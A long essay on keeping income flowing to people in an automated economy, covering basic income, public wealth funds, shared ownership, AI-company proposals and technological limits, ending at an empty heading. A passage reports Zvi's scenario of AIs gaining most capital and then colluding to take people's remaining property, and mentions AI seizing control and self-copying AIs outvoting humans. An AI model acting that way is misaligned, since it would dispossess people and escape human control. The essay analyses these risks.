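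The order of events should reassure people in established democracies more than it does Drago and Laine. They call the path narrow and note that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. If the main danger is sudden wealth in the hands of an unaccountable government, a country that already has strong courts and honest elections when automation arrives has a real advantage. The same evidence is discouraging for autocracies.

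Norway is only a partial test, though. About 70 per cent of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on workers' wages and spending, and Norwegians staff its army and civil service. It shows that oil money doesn't have to corrupt a democracy that still needs its people. Saudi Arabia gets 75 per cent of its revenue from oil, which is closer to the position of an automated state, but it was never a democracy. No country has had both Norway's institutions and a population whose work the state could do without.

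The share of revenue that a state raises without taxing workers is evidently a poor guide, by itself, to how it treats them. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to the share Norway gets from oil, but it is one of the five poorest countries in the world. This casts doubt on a warning sign that Drago and Laine propose. They suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold when states depend on companies for revenue as heavily as Norway, Saudi Arabia and Congo depend on resources. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue.

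### Pensioners and the disabled

Trammell and Ho think the dependence argument may be too fatalistic. Essentially every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour isn't considered very valuable, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the old. They see no law of nature preventing a society from supporting such people indefinitely.

Pensions are a good counterexample to the claim that states spend only on people who will repay them through future work. No government expects a 90-year-old to return to work and repay what it spends on them. But working voters have selfish reasons to support pensions. They expect to grow old themselves, and without pensions many of them would have to support their parents. Pensioners also vote in large numbers, own a lot of property, and can claim to have paid for their pensions while they worked.

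An owner of robots has much less reason to expect to need a basic income. An owner with a 1 per cent chance of ruin each year still has a 26 per cent chance of being ruined within 30 years, and might want a public safety net. But the owner could buy private insurance or spread the fortune over many companies, and either would probably cost less than supporting most of the population.

People with severe disabilities from birth are a closer comparison. Healthy adults know they will never be in exactly that position, yet rich countries support such people anyway. Compassion and a sense of fairness evidently influence politics, even if the payments are often meagre. But the group is small, so supporting it costs little. Supporting everybody would take a larger share of the owners' income, though perhaps less than people imagine. Bourne's payment would take about an eighth if owners receive nearly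 all income.

The comparison also leaves out that people on a basic income would be a majority. Disabled people depend on the sympathy of voters who aren't disabled, but if nine in ten people receive a basic income, they can vote for it out of self-interest. That makes it politically safer than disability benefits as long as voters control what the state does. If voters lost that control, recipients would be worse off than disabled people are now, because they would cost more to support and would have no majority of workers to speak for them.

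Pensions can't show how a state would behave if nobody's work mattered. Every country that pays them today needs most of its adults to work, and those adults could strike or vote the government out if it let their parents starve. The evidence supports Trammell and Ho's claim that such generosity is possible, but it can't establish that the generosity would last without workers to defend it.

### How owners could hold one another to the payment

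Trammell and Ho also explain how payments could continue even if every owner would prefer not to pay. If one rich citizen cheats on taxes today, the others help to enforce payment, because their own taxes fund the courts. They keep paying because the same courts would punish them if they stopped. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change.

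A simple repeated game shows when this works. Let v be what an owner gains each year, as a share of income, from the legal order's secure title to property, enforceable contracts and trade with other owners. Each member pays t a year for the basic income. An owner who cheats keeps t for one year, and the others then exclude the cheat for good. Owners value a dollar next year at d dollars now, where d, the discount factor, is a little below one.

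An owner who always pays gains v − t every year, and the whole stream is worth (v − t)/(1 − d) today. A cheat gains v this year and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good if (v − t)/(1 − d) ≥ v, which simplifies to

v ≥ t/d.

If t is 20 per cent of income and d is 0.95, v has to be at least about 21 per cent. The table gives the smallest v that keeps an owner paying. The lowest rate covers only Bourne's payment, and the highest is roughly what a fully automated country would have to collect to fund both that payment and today's other spending.

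| Payment, as a share of the owner's income | Patient owner (d = 0.95) | Less patient (d = 0.8) | Very impatient (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6% | 13.3% | 15.8% | 25.2% |
| 20% | 21.1% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| 38% | 40.0% | 47.5% | 76.0% |

For most owners v is probably far above these figures. A shareholder would lose nearly everything if no court recognised their title and nobody would trade with them. But v could fall too low for Carvalho's self-sufficient family. If its robots could provide 85 per cent of its present standard of living without outside help, v would be only 15 per cent, and the family would rather leave than pay a fifth of its income.

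But robots and computers wear out, and a family can't easily make new chips at home. Carvalho himself reports that one Taiwanese company makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. Human-level AI might help more companies enter the business, but a chip factory and its thousands of suppliers still wouldn't fit on an estate. As long as technology stays roughly at that stage, nearly every owner needs to trade with others, which makes exclusion a serious punishment.

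Slow detection weakens the threat more than impatience does. If it takes n years to discover and exclude a cheat, the condition becomes v ≥ t/dⁿ. With t at 20 per cent and d at 0.95, increasing the delay from one year to ten raises the required v from 21 to 33 per cent. Owners who can hide profits in a tax haven for decades may therefore cheat even if they value the legal order highly.

The other owners also have to be willing to carry out the punishment. A thousand owners of similar size would lose little by refusing to trade with one of them. But if they all depend on a single company for chips or AI, they can't exclude it without ruining themselves, so it can stop paying and remain a member. Carvalho warns that the largest AI companies could go further and withhold their systems from whole countries, much like a national strike. People living on a basic income in an automated economy would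 be unable to strike.

### How the payments could stop

The same game has another equilibrium, in which no owner pays. Suppose nobody contributes to the basic income and nobody expects to be shut out of the legal order for refusing. An owner who starts paying then gives up 20 per cent of income and gains nothing in return, so each owner keeps the money.

Owners could stop funding the basic income without giving up law and order. Suppose 5 of the 20 per cent they pay goes to courts and police, and the other 15 to the basic income. Owners could agree to exclude only those who fail to pay the 5 per cent. That agreement holds whenever v is at least 5.3 per cent, so it is easier to sustain than one that also funds the basic income, and it lets every owner keep another 15 per cent of their income each year. Owners have no self-interested reason to prefer the agreement that includes everyone else.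 They stay with it because each expects the others to, and because a change would be hard to organise.

Trammell and Ho describe a limiting case, a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which robot owners cooperate with one another only if each makes a yearly gift to the rest of the population. No government is involved. The gifts could in principle continue forever, but they could also end if a shock disrupted the pattern of past behaviour or the owners struck a new bargain. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

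A financial crisis could unsettle the arrangement. If the state excused owners from paying for two years and then didn't penalize those who paid late, owners would learn that the penalty isn't automatic. A new bargain is also more likely when there are few owners, since ten families can negotiate more easily than a million shareholders. The extreme concentration of wealth that Trammell and Patel expect would therefore make the payments easier to abolish, even if it also made them easier to afford.

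Fear about the future has little effect on the required v. If owners think there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the whole legal order will collapse, their discount factor falls from 0.95 to about 0.86, but the required v rises only from 21 to 23 per cent. A foreign country that offers the same protection at lower cost is more dangerous. An owner who can move there gives up almost nothing by leaving, however valuable the legal order is, so only the cost of moving keeps that owner paying.

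In a democratic state, recipients help decide whether the payments continue. They can vote to punish tax evasion even when every owner would prefer to forgive it, and they have no reason to accept a bargain that excludes them. Shares, a public fund or switches that stop the machines would give them more to withhold.

Without such power, a society that stopped paying would find it much harder to resume payments than it had been to stop them. Any owner who resumed payments alone would lose money, and the people who most wanted the payments back would have no work to withdraw and perhaps no effective vote. They would have to wait until enough owners changed their minds at the same time, or until one group of owners needed their help against another.

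## Giving people ownership instead of payments

If a government stops paying its citizens, those who own part of an automated economy still have something to live on or bargain with. Trammell and Ho rank the main ways of sharing such an economy's income by how much control citizens get over the capital that produces it. A *sovereign wealth fund* is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for dividends or public services. *Universal basic capital* gives every person income-earning assets, such as shares. The table lists these approaches from least citizen control to most.

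| Design | Who controls the capital | What citizens can do if payments stop | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Appeal to the donors | Donors choose who benefits |
| Basic income | Private owners, whom the state taxes | Vote, protest or sue | Any budget can cut the payment |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | Elect a government that will pay out again | Politicians raid the fund |
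| Universal basic capital | Citizens, as shareholders | Live on dividends or sell shares | People sell too early |
| Universal basic capital with switches | Citizens, directly | Shut down their own machines | Sabotage and blackmail |

Payments from a sovereign wealth fund are easier to restore after a cut than a basic income of the same amount. If a government abolishes a basic income, it no longer needs the tax that funded it, and the owners who paid that tax keep the money. The public still owns a fund's shares if the government stops paying out the dividends, so a later government can resume payments without a new tax. The fund also receives its dividends even if a company moves abroad, and it can vote at shareholder meetings.

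In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a philanthropic fund inside the company, if its stockholders approve. According to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, the fund might give to charities or pay money to "specific populations", but Anthropic has not yet explained how it will govern the fund. It chose a limited-liability company over a foundation, which would have to distribute at least 5 per cent of its endowment. People who hoped for money from the fund would have no legal claim to it. Elon Musk, by contrast, intends to give every American child one share in SpaceX, according to Mint's *Safety net cue*, and a child who received a share would own it even if Musk later changed his mind.

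### How politicians changed the rules in Alaska and Norway

Alaska's Permanent Fund belongs to the state. Voters created it in 1976 by amending the constitution, which sends at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the fund and lets politicians spend the earnings but not the principal. From the early 1980s, an ordinary law gave residents a dividend of about half the fund's average earnings over five years. The dividend was so popular that in 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to put some of the earnings into the state budget.

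Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax to fall back on. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut it from just over $2,000 to $1,022. One sitting and two former state senators sued. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year, regardless of the formula. Lawmakers then limited yearly withdrawals to about 5 per cent of the fund's average value, but didn't settle how much of that should go to residents. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive, and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which then bought more than three times as much.

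Alaskans could vote and go to court, and their dividend was popular, but the state still cut it by half in one year. The fund's principal, which the constitution protects, survived. A country that wanted a reliable dividend would therefore have to protect the payout rule in its constitution as well as the principal.

Norway's fund also belongs to the state. The finance ministry is responsible for it and the central bank invests it. The state deposits its oil income, and since 2001 a fiscal guideline has limited withdrawals, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. Politicians first estimated that return at 4 per cent and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. They can withdraw more in a bad year. Norwegians receive no cheque, because the money pays for public services.

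Norway's politicians tightened the rule for their fund, while Alaska's abandoned theirs. This is probably due more to Norway's other taxes, which let it leave the fund alone, than to its politicians' virtue. Alaska has to pay for the dividend, schools and roads from the same money each year. A fully automated country that relied on its fund for everything would be in Alaska's position.

### Shares people can sell and machines they can stop

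With universal basic capital, citizens own shares in companies, which pay them dividends directly. To end this income, a government would have to seize the shares or tax the dividends away.

Somebody who sold their shares to pay a debt would have nothing left to live on. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry, partly through later auctions that were rigged. A state can forbid people to sell or borrow against their shares, but then shareholders couldn't leave a company whose managers were cheating them. Letting people exchange shares for other shares, but not for cash, would avoid both problems.

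A state could instead pay cash and let people choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might give people ownership directly. First, people used to living on wages may save too little. Second, concentrated capital endangers everyone because its owners could use it to seize political power, so each person who owns some also protects others. Trammell and Ho compare this with the American Founders' argument for widespread gun ownership. Third, large investors can buy into private firms that small savers can't, and a public fund could do so on everyone's behalf.

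The last design in the table gives each citizen some machines or buildings and a device that can redirect, shut down or even destroy them. Trammell and Ho offer it mainly to illustrate the principle, and they warn of "immense risks". It would restore something like the power workers once had to strike, because citizens could stop production by turning off their machines, though they would lose their own income while they did.

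The danger of the switches depends on how many people have to act together. Suppose 100,000 people own a power station, and each has a one in 100,000 chance a year of using the switch through malice, error or a stolen code. If any one owner can shut the station down alone, the chance of at least one shutdown a year is 63 per cent. If it takes 10,000 owners, accidental shutdowns become extremely unlikely, but a deliberate strike needs 10,000 people to organise while the police are watching. Small separate machines would be safer, because one reckless owner could stop very little. The switch would also have to work independently of the machine's software, or whoever wrote the next update could disable it.

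### What companies and politicians have proposed

Nobody in power has proposed the switches, but several people have proposed public funds. One is Sam Altman, whose company helped pay for the basic income trial in Texas and Illinois. In May 2026 he said that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). The blogger Weeks quotes him as wanting "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

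A share of compute would give each person some computing capacity to use or rent out. Its long-term value would depend on whether it was a fixed amount or a fraction of the total. If the rent for a given amount of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, a fixed amount that earned $12,000 at first would earn about $340 after ten years. A fixed fraction of all computing would hold its value much better as long as the total kept growing.

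OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund, among ideas it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Fortune (2026), the fund would be nationally managed, AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and citizens would receive the returns. The Decoder reports that it would hold shares in the wider economy as well as in AI companies. Holding shares outside AI companies is sensible because competition might make AI cheap and leave the profits with the firms that use it.

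Altman has also suggested that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) give the government 5 per cent of their shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value these shares at about $800 billion and object that the fund would run out. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year while their price rose by 10 per cent a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade and have no shares left. Hill and Menke want a permanent fund instead.

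Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would require every company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue to make a one-time transfer of 50 per cent of its equity to a public fund, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Companies would also hand over half of any shares they issued later, so they couldn't dilute the public's stake by issuing more. Seven commissioners, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and pay Americans 5 per cent of it a year. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts the fund's value at $7 trillion.

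The next table compares these plans with the two existing funds. It assumes 340 million Americans, and the figures for Alaska are approximate.

| Fund | Value per person | Withdrawn each year | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's plan | $2,400 | A tenth of the shares | $410 on average for ten years, then nothing |
| Sanders's plan | $21,000 | 5% | $1,000 |
| Alaska | $110,000 | About 5% | $5,000, of which residents got $1,000 in 2025 |
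| Norway | $390,000 | About 3% | $12,000, spent on public services |

Norway's fund could pay every Norwegian about as much as Bourne's basic income would pay an American. Sanders's fund would have to be more than ten times as large to do the same. It could grow that large if AI took over most work and the companies' value rose accordingly. The best argument for taking shares early is that they would gain value just as wages fell, but they could also become worthless. Cameron argues that AI companies are too unlike the industries behind funds such as Norway's. An oilfield holds the same oil whoever drills it, but an AI company can lose its lead within months. The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026) similarly points out that Anthropic is losing money, so its pledge is worth only what investors will pay for the shares.

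A large public stake in AI companies also changes how the state behaves. LPE Project, a left-leaning website on law and political economy, considers this an advantage because the public would gain influence over how the companies are run. But a government that depends on AI profits has less reason to restrain the companies. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund while Anthropic stayed out. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own lack of profits.

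Alex Bores proposed an AI Dividend while running for Congress. It would combine shares in leading AI companies with the token tax and fewer tax breaks for investing in AI. Payments would begin automatically if, for example, the share of people working or seeking work kept falling, or productivity rose quickly without new jobs. According to Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast*, this makes the programme depend on economic conditions rather than "political discretion". Alaska's experience suggests otherwise, since its dividend formula was also automatic until a governor vetoed the money. Still, Bores told Semafor that the state should act before a few companies capture the gains. A fund that starts buying shares only after wages collapse would pay far more for them.

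Anthropic sorts its ideas by how many people lose their jobs. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) listed nine proposals, mostly from outside experts, and kept sovereign wealth funds for the fastest and most disruptive scenarios. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* attaches a later set to unemployment rates:

- At about 5 per cent, more people could open publicly backed investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies as well as index funds. Workers would also get training grants and insurance against falling wages.
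- At about 10 per cent, the priority would be larger unemployment benefits, and the state might pay firms to replace workers more slowly.
- At unprecedented levels, the options would include a basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity.

Anthropic offers to help fund these measures, and it concedes that taxes on compute or tokens would reduce its profits. But the plan postpones most redistribution of ownership until unemployment is worst, when people have lost most of their bargaining power. The first-stage accounts are an exception and might matter more than they seem to, because people would acquire shares while they still had wages to invest.

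Google DeepMind's economists have compared many more options in two works, both called *Economic Policy for AGI*. The first, an essay by Jacobs and Imas (2026) for the DeepMind Institute, assesses eleven policies on whether they give people agency and democratic power, protect their welfare, work across different scenarios and are feasible. The second, a research paper, used an automated system of several agents to assess 24 policies and recommends starting with a negative income tax, which pays people who earn little and reduces the payment as they earn more. This tax adapts well to mild disruption, but it belongs beside the basic income in Trammell and Ho's ranking because recipients control no capital. Google has a financial interest in which policy is chosen, as one of the six companies that would give up shares under Altman's plan.

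Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that redistribution volunteered by AI companies "cannot work", because people usually have to force the powerful to accept a social contract. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the nineteenth century, in which elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. But the conclusion is too strong, since people kept the vote after that fear had passed. A company's offer is worth most if legislators turn it into shares that the company can't take back.

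### A share is also a promise

A share is an entry in a register, and it has value only while courts make companies honour it. This is the strongest objection to relying on ownership, and Zvi collects several versions of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, mocks the idea that an artificial superintelligence would care about human property law. He compares relying on that law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Jan Kulveit, first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes people who first insist that their labour will always be valuable, then give that up and insist that their shares will be. Zvi himself has doubts about property rights even in normal times.

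The objection is that people could lose ownership for the same reason payments might stop. If they have no economic or military power, whoever has it can cancel their shares as easily as their basic income.

The reply is that ownership spread across many people is harder to take away. In the repeated game described earlier, owners could drop the basic income and keep the courts and police that protect their own wealth. Cancelling the shares of millions of small investors is riskier for them, because it breaks the rule that protects everyone's property, and large owners might fear that theirs would be taken next. Seizing shares is also more visible than ending a payment, which a government can do by leaving it out of the budget.

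History supports this reply only partly. Argentina nationalised its private pension accounts in 2008, and Hungary took over most of its own from 2010. Both governments were short of money. They replaced the assets of millions of small savers with promises of a state pension, while large owners kept their factories. Because a few institutions held all the accounts, the governments didn't have to pursue savers individually. Shares in one central register would be just as easy to take, and non-voting shares would be even easier to single out. Seizing a country's houses would be much harder, because somebody would have to evict the people living in them.

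These objections differ in how much they depend on superintelligence. Yudkowsky's objection depends on it almost completely, because he imagines a power that no court or army could restrain. If AI stays at human level and people still command the police, legal ownership of shares would be about as secure as it is now. Kulveit's objection requires only human-level AI, so it applies fully to this scenario. The risk that an ordinary government seizes the shares doesn't depend on AI.

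### If AIs could own property

People could also lose ownership of most of the economy without anyone seizing their property. Zvi points out that if the law let AIs own capital, the best returns would go to AIs instructed to pursue them. Some writers favour letting AIs own property because it would give them a stake in the legal system, and because AIs that can't own anything may find it hard to trade.

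Even if AIs are no better at investing than people, they could come to own most capital by reinvesting more of their returns. Suppose they begin with 1 per cent of all capital, earn 10 per cent a year and reinvest everything, since they don't need to spend money on food or holidays. People earn the same return but save only 40 per cent of it. The AIs then own 14 per cent of the capital after 50 years and 73 per cent after 100. If the AIs earn 12 per cent while people still earn 10, they own 94 per cent after a century. Zvi expects that they might then cooperate to take what people still had, while continuing to respect one another's property.

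The slow part of this process doesn't require superintelligence, but it can happen only if the law allows it. A state could require every company, trust and foundation to have human beneficiaries and to pay them a minimum share of its profits each year. Without the minimum payment, an AI managing a trust could pay the beneficiaries nothing, reinvest all the trust's income, and control the capital as completely as an owner would.

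## Living with technology that is still far from its physical limits

Laws on who may own machines, like the other safeguards described so far, have to keep working as people invent new things. Technology is still far from its physical limits, so a society with human-level AI would face more surprises than one near those limits. Major inventions would keep coming for centuries, or for a few decades if research sped up enough.

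### The room that physics leaves

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 trillion watts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 trillion watts, or 9,100 times as much. The table shows how many years of steady growth it would take for energy use to reach that level and two others.

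| Energy that people could capture | Multiple of present use | Years at 2% growth | At 5% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on under 2% of the oceans or deserts | 100 | 233 | 94 | 18 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9,100 | 460 | 187 | 35 |
| The Sun's whole output | 20 trillion | 1,550 | 628 | 117 |

The first row comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by MacAskill and Moorhouse, who study how AI might speed up research. The 2 per cent column is close to the past growth rate of energy demand, which has grown six-fold in 75 years, or about 2.4 per cent a year. The world economy has grown 14-fold in the same period.

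On Earth, growth in energy use would have to slow before reaching the second row. Clamons explains in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* that the atmosphere absorbs or reflects roughly half of the sunlight, and that nearly all captured energy ends up as heat. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

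Computing has even more room to improve. Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases a bit, the smallest unit of information. That minimum is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A modern chip uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers erases between N and N log N bits, or 16 to 64 here. The chip therefore uses roughly 800,000 to 3 million times the minimum, not counting the energy used to fetch the numbers from memory.

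The arithmetic for one AI worker takes about 1,500 watts today, using the lowest estimate of the brain's computing, 10¹⁶ operations a second. At Landauer's limit it would take less than two thousandths of a watt. If engineers made chips thousands of times more efficient, which would still be short of that limit, the same power station could run thousands of times as many AI workers without making any of them smarter. A law limiting the number of copies would become harder to enforce with each generation of chips.

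Nobody knows how close engineers can get to the physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports that efficiency doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009. At that pace, computers would reach the limit in 31 to 34 years, and at half that pace in more than 60. Only reversible computing, which keeps enough information to work out the inputs from the outputs, could use less energy than the limit allows, but the general methods for it can need far more memory or time.

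### Could growth reach 30 per cent a year?

An economy growing at 30 per cent a year doubles every 2.6 years. When Bostrom reviewed the history of the world economy in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), it was doubling about every 20 years. He points out that farming and then industry each shortened the doubling time drastically, so another such jump would have precedents.

The case for a jump is that robots could mine the materials, make the parts and assemble more robots, factories and power stations. Adding machines would then no longer require more workers to run them. Based on how quickly factories and robots are built today, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that output could double every few years, or even every few months.

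The argument against rapid progress is that some things can't speed up. Drug trials take time however many researchers there are, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept all of this, but reply that AI could design much better experiments, and that fast progress in some fields could make up for slow progress in others. That reply works better for research than for production, where a factory missing one part or permit stands idle. In this scenario AI can do only "nearly all" work, so the work people still do would cause some of the delays. In Benzell and Ye's simulations, which include many ordinary obstacles to investment, AI adds only about two percentage points to yearly growth.

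A single industry can grow by 30 per cent a year, as solar power did in 2025, partly by supplying growth that other sources would otherwise have met. Clamons calculates that if solar power kept growing at its present rate, by about 2070 it would need more light than the whole Earth receives, so he expects its growth to level off this century. After full automation, it seems possible for a whole economy to grow by 30 per cent a year for a few years, but not for energy use to grow that fast for 35 years unless most industry moves into space.

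### Why no settlement would be safe yet

The slow columns of the table still leave a problem for anyone who wants a lasting settlement, meaning an arrangement for sharing income and power. Bostrom proposes what he calls the technological completion conjecture. Unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, he suggests, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. From this conjecture one can argue that no settlement is safe before technological maturity:

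1. If research continues, people will eventually gain nearly every capability that physics permits.
2. Some of these capabilities will change which countries can defeat which, what assets are worth, or how cheaply a few people can kill many.
3. A settlement lasts only while the people who could overturn it gain more by keeping it.
4. Each major invention can change what they would gain, so the settlement remains at risk until there are no more such inventions to make.

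A new kind of computer could make a public fund's shares in chip companies worthless, and its owners would not be bound by any existing agreement. The risk adds up even if most inventions are harmless. Suppose one major invention arrives every ten years and each has a 5 per cent chance of ending the settlement. The settlement has a 60 per cent chance of lasting a century. If ten such inventions arrive every decade, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent.

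Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some capability is physically possible but too hard to reach however long people try, or if it depends on one particular technology that nobody develops. Neither exception helps a settlement much, because a single disruptive invention is enough to upset it, even if the conjecture is only roughly true. The third premise is more doubtful. People often keep to an arrangement out of habit or principle when they could gain by breaking it, as support for disabled people shows.

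Human-level AI might speed up technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is more likely than not to compress a century of progress into a decade. They estimate that this would require research effort to grow 10,000-fold in those ten years, even allowing for slow experiments. Their cautious projection is ten-million-fold growth in the decade after AI matches human researchers, from more chips and more efficient software. This projection doesn't require any AI to be smarter than a person, so it applies to a world without superintelligence unless something limits the number of copies of the AI.

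Their paper lists the "grand challenges" that would then arrive close together. AI might seize control, or a ruler might use a robot army that never disobeys. Others include new weapons, regimes that make their values permanent, the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, competition that rewards recklessness, disruption to how people find out what is true, abundance, and unknown unknowns. Several of these would reopen the question of who gets the income. For instance, a company that mined asteroids might own more than all the taxpayers on Earth while no country had a clear right to tax it.

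### Inventions that put everyone at risk

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning helpful, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and technologies can't be un-invented. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing terrible crimes, countries can't reliably solve shared problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

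| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Who does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | A small group can destroy a city with common materials | A few people who want destruction |
| "Safe first strike" | Whoever attacks first wins and survives | Governments afraid of one another |
| "Worse global warming" | Many slightly harmful acts add up to a disaster | Ordinary people acting for their own benefit |
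| "Surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Scientists who believe it is safe |

The first example is the most relevant to a society with human-level AI, because an AI as able as a good biologist could help someone who lacks that skill. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or at least 340 people in the United States, would cause mass destruction and couldn't be deterred. A basic income might reduce their number by leaving fewer people desperate, but Bostrom estimates that even halving their number would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A future weapon might need anywhere from one willing attacker to thousands, so halving the number helps only in the few cases where there would have been enough attackers before the reduction but not after it.

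He considers much stronger policing a more general answer to this danger. In his illustration, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. A system meant to protect against home-made weapons in this way would also let a government stop a protest before it began, so people on a basic income could lose one of their last ways to defend the payment.

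Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. New defences can remove a vulnerability. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest preparing for engineered diseases with better protective equipment, ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, and early detection of new pathogens. But Bostrom warns that even at technological maturity, attackers might have the advantage over defenders, so reaching maturity wouldn't guarantee safety.

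### Rivals that buy weapons instead

A country that pays a basic income may have a rival that spends the equivalent sum on its army. Suppose two countries have equal economies and each spends 3 per cent of GDP on its armed forces. One also spends 12.6 per cent on Bourne's payment of $1,000 a month. The other pays no basic income and spends that 12.6 per cent on its armed forces as well, so its annual military budget is 5.2 times as large. When armies needed healthy soldiers and munitions workers, spending on people was partly spending on defence. With robot soldiers and automated factories, that overlap disappears and the two compete for the same money.

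But abolishing a basic income frees robots and steel for the army only if nobody else uses them. If the rival's owners spend the 12.6 per cent on mansions and yachts, its army has no more missiles than before. A country's military potential depends on total consumption, by rich and poor, so a rival is more dangerous if its government can hold down everybody's consumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that authoritarian countries might grow faster because they can reinvest more of their output.

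Growth weakens the pressure from an arms race if the payment has fixed buying power. In an economy ten times as large, the same payment costs only 1.3 per cent of GDP, and a rival that abolished it could raise its military spending from 3 to 4.3 per cent of GDP. An arms race is a much greater threat to a payment that rises with GDP than to a fixed one that covers food and rent.

Countries also don't need to match each other's weapons as long as each could retaliate after any attack. Bostrom describes how the United States and the Soviet Union reached that position by the mid-1960s, partly because neither could hope to find all the other's missile submarines. A cheap way to track submarines or an effective missile defence could end that security, and a country that expected its rival to perfect such a defence might attack before it was ready. Even after decades in which nuclear deterrence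 had kept a basic income secure, a single discovery could force a government to fund an emergency arms programme from the same budget.

### More people, and copies of people

A fixed income also buys less for each person if more people share it. Ordinary births add people too slowly to matter much over a century. A population growing by 1 per cent a year takes 70 years to double, while an economy growing by 2 per cent takes 35, and birth rates in most rich countries are low anyway.

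Over several centuries the answer could change. If 1 per cent of the population belongs to groups that grow by 3 per cent a year while everyone else's numbers stay the same, the two populations will be equal after about 155 years. A payment for every child would remove one of the usual limits on family size. But the calculation assumes that children keep their parents' customs for five or six generations, and many wouldn't.

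The economist Robin Hanson argues that copied minds would bring the problem on much faster. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines that engineers scan human brains and run them as software. Owners and the minds themselves keep making copies as long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, so wages fall to about the cost of the hardware. Bostrom adds that such a mind could reproduce in minutes or hours, limited by computing power, and that each copy would start with all the skills of the original.

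If the law counts copies of a software mind as people, a basic income could pay for the copying. Suppose the state has $4.08 trillion a year to share, which is Bourne's payment for 340 million Americans. With enough hardware, copies of a single mind that doubled once a day would outnumber those Americans after 29 days. Copying would pay for itself until each share fell to the cost of running one more copy. If that cost is $1,000 a year, there would then be about 4.1 billion claimants, each receiving $1,000, which is too little for a human to live on.

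A state could pay only biological humans, or it could require a mind that copies itself to divide its payment among the copies. The second rule seems fairer if the copies can suffer and have plans of their own. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that giving each AI instance a vote would hand most political power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest, and those minds could then vote to change the rule. Scanning a brain may be far beyond the technology of this scenario, but people can already copy AI software. The danger would begin when a state decided to give AI systems votes or a share of the income, and the state could settle the rules on copying before then.

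### Two centuries of upheaval

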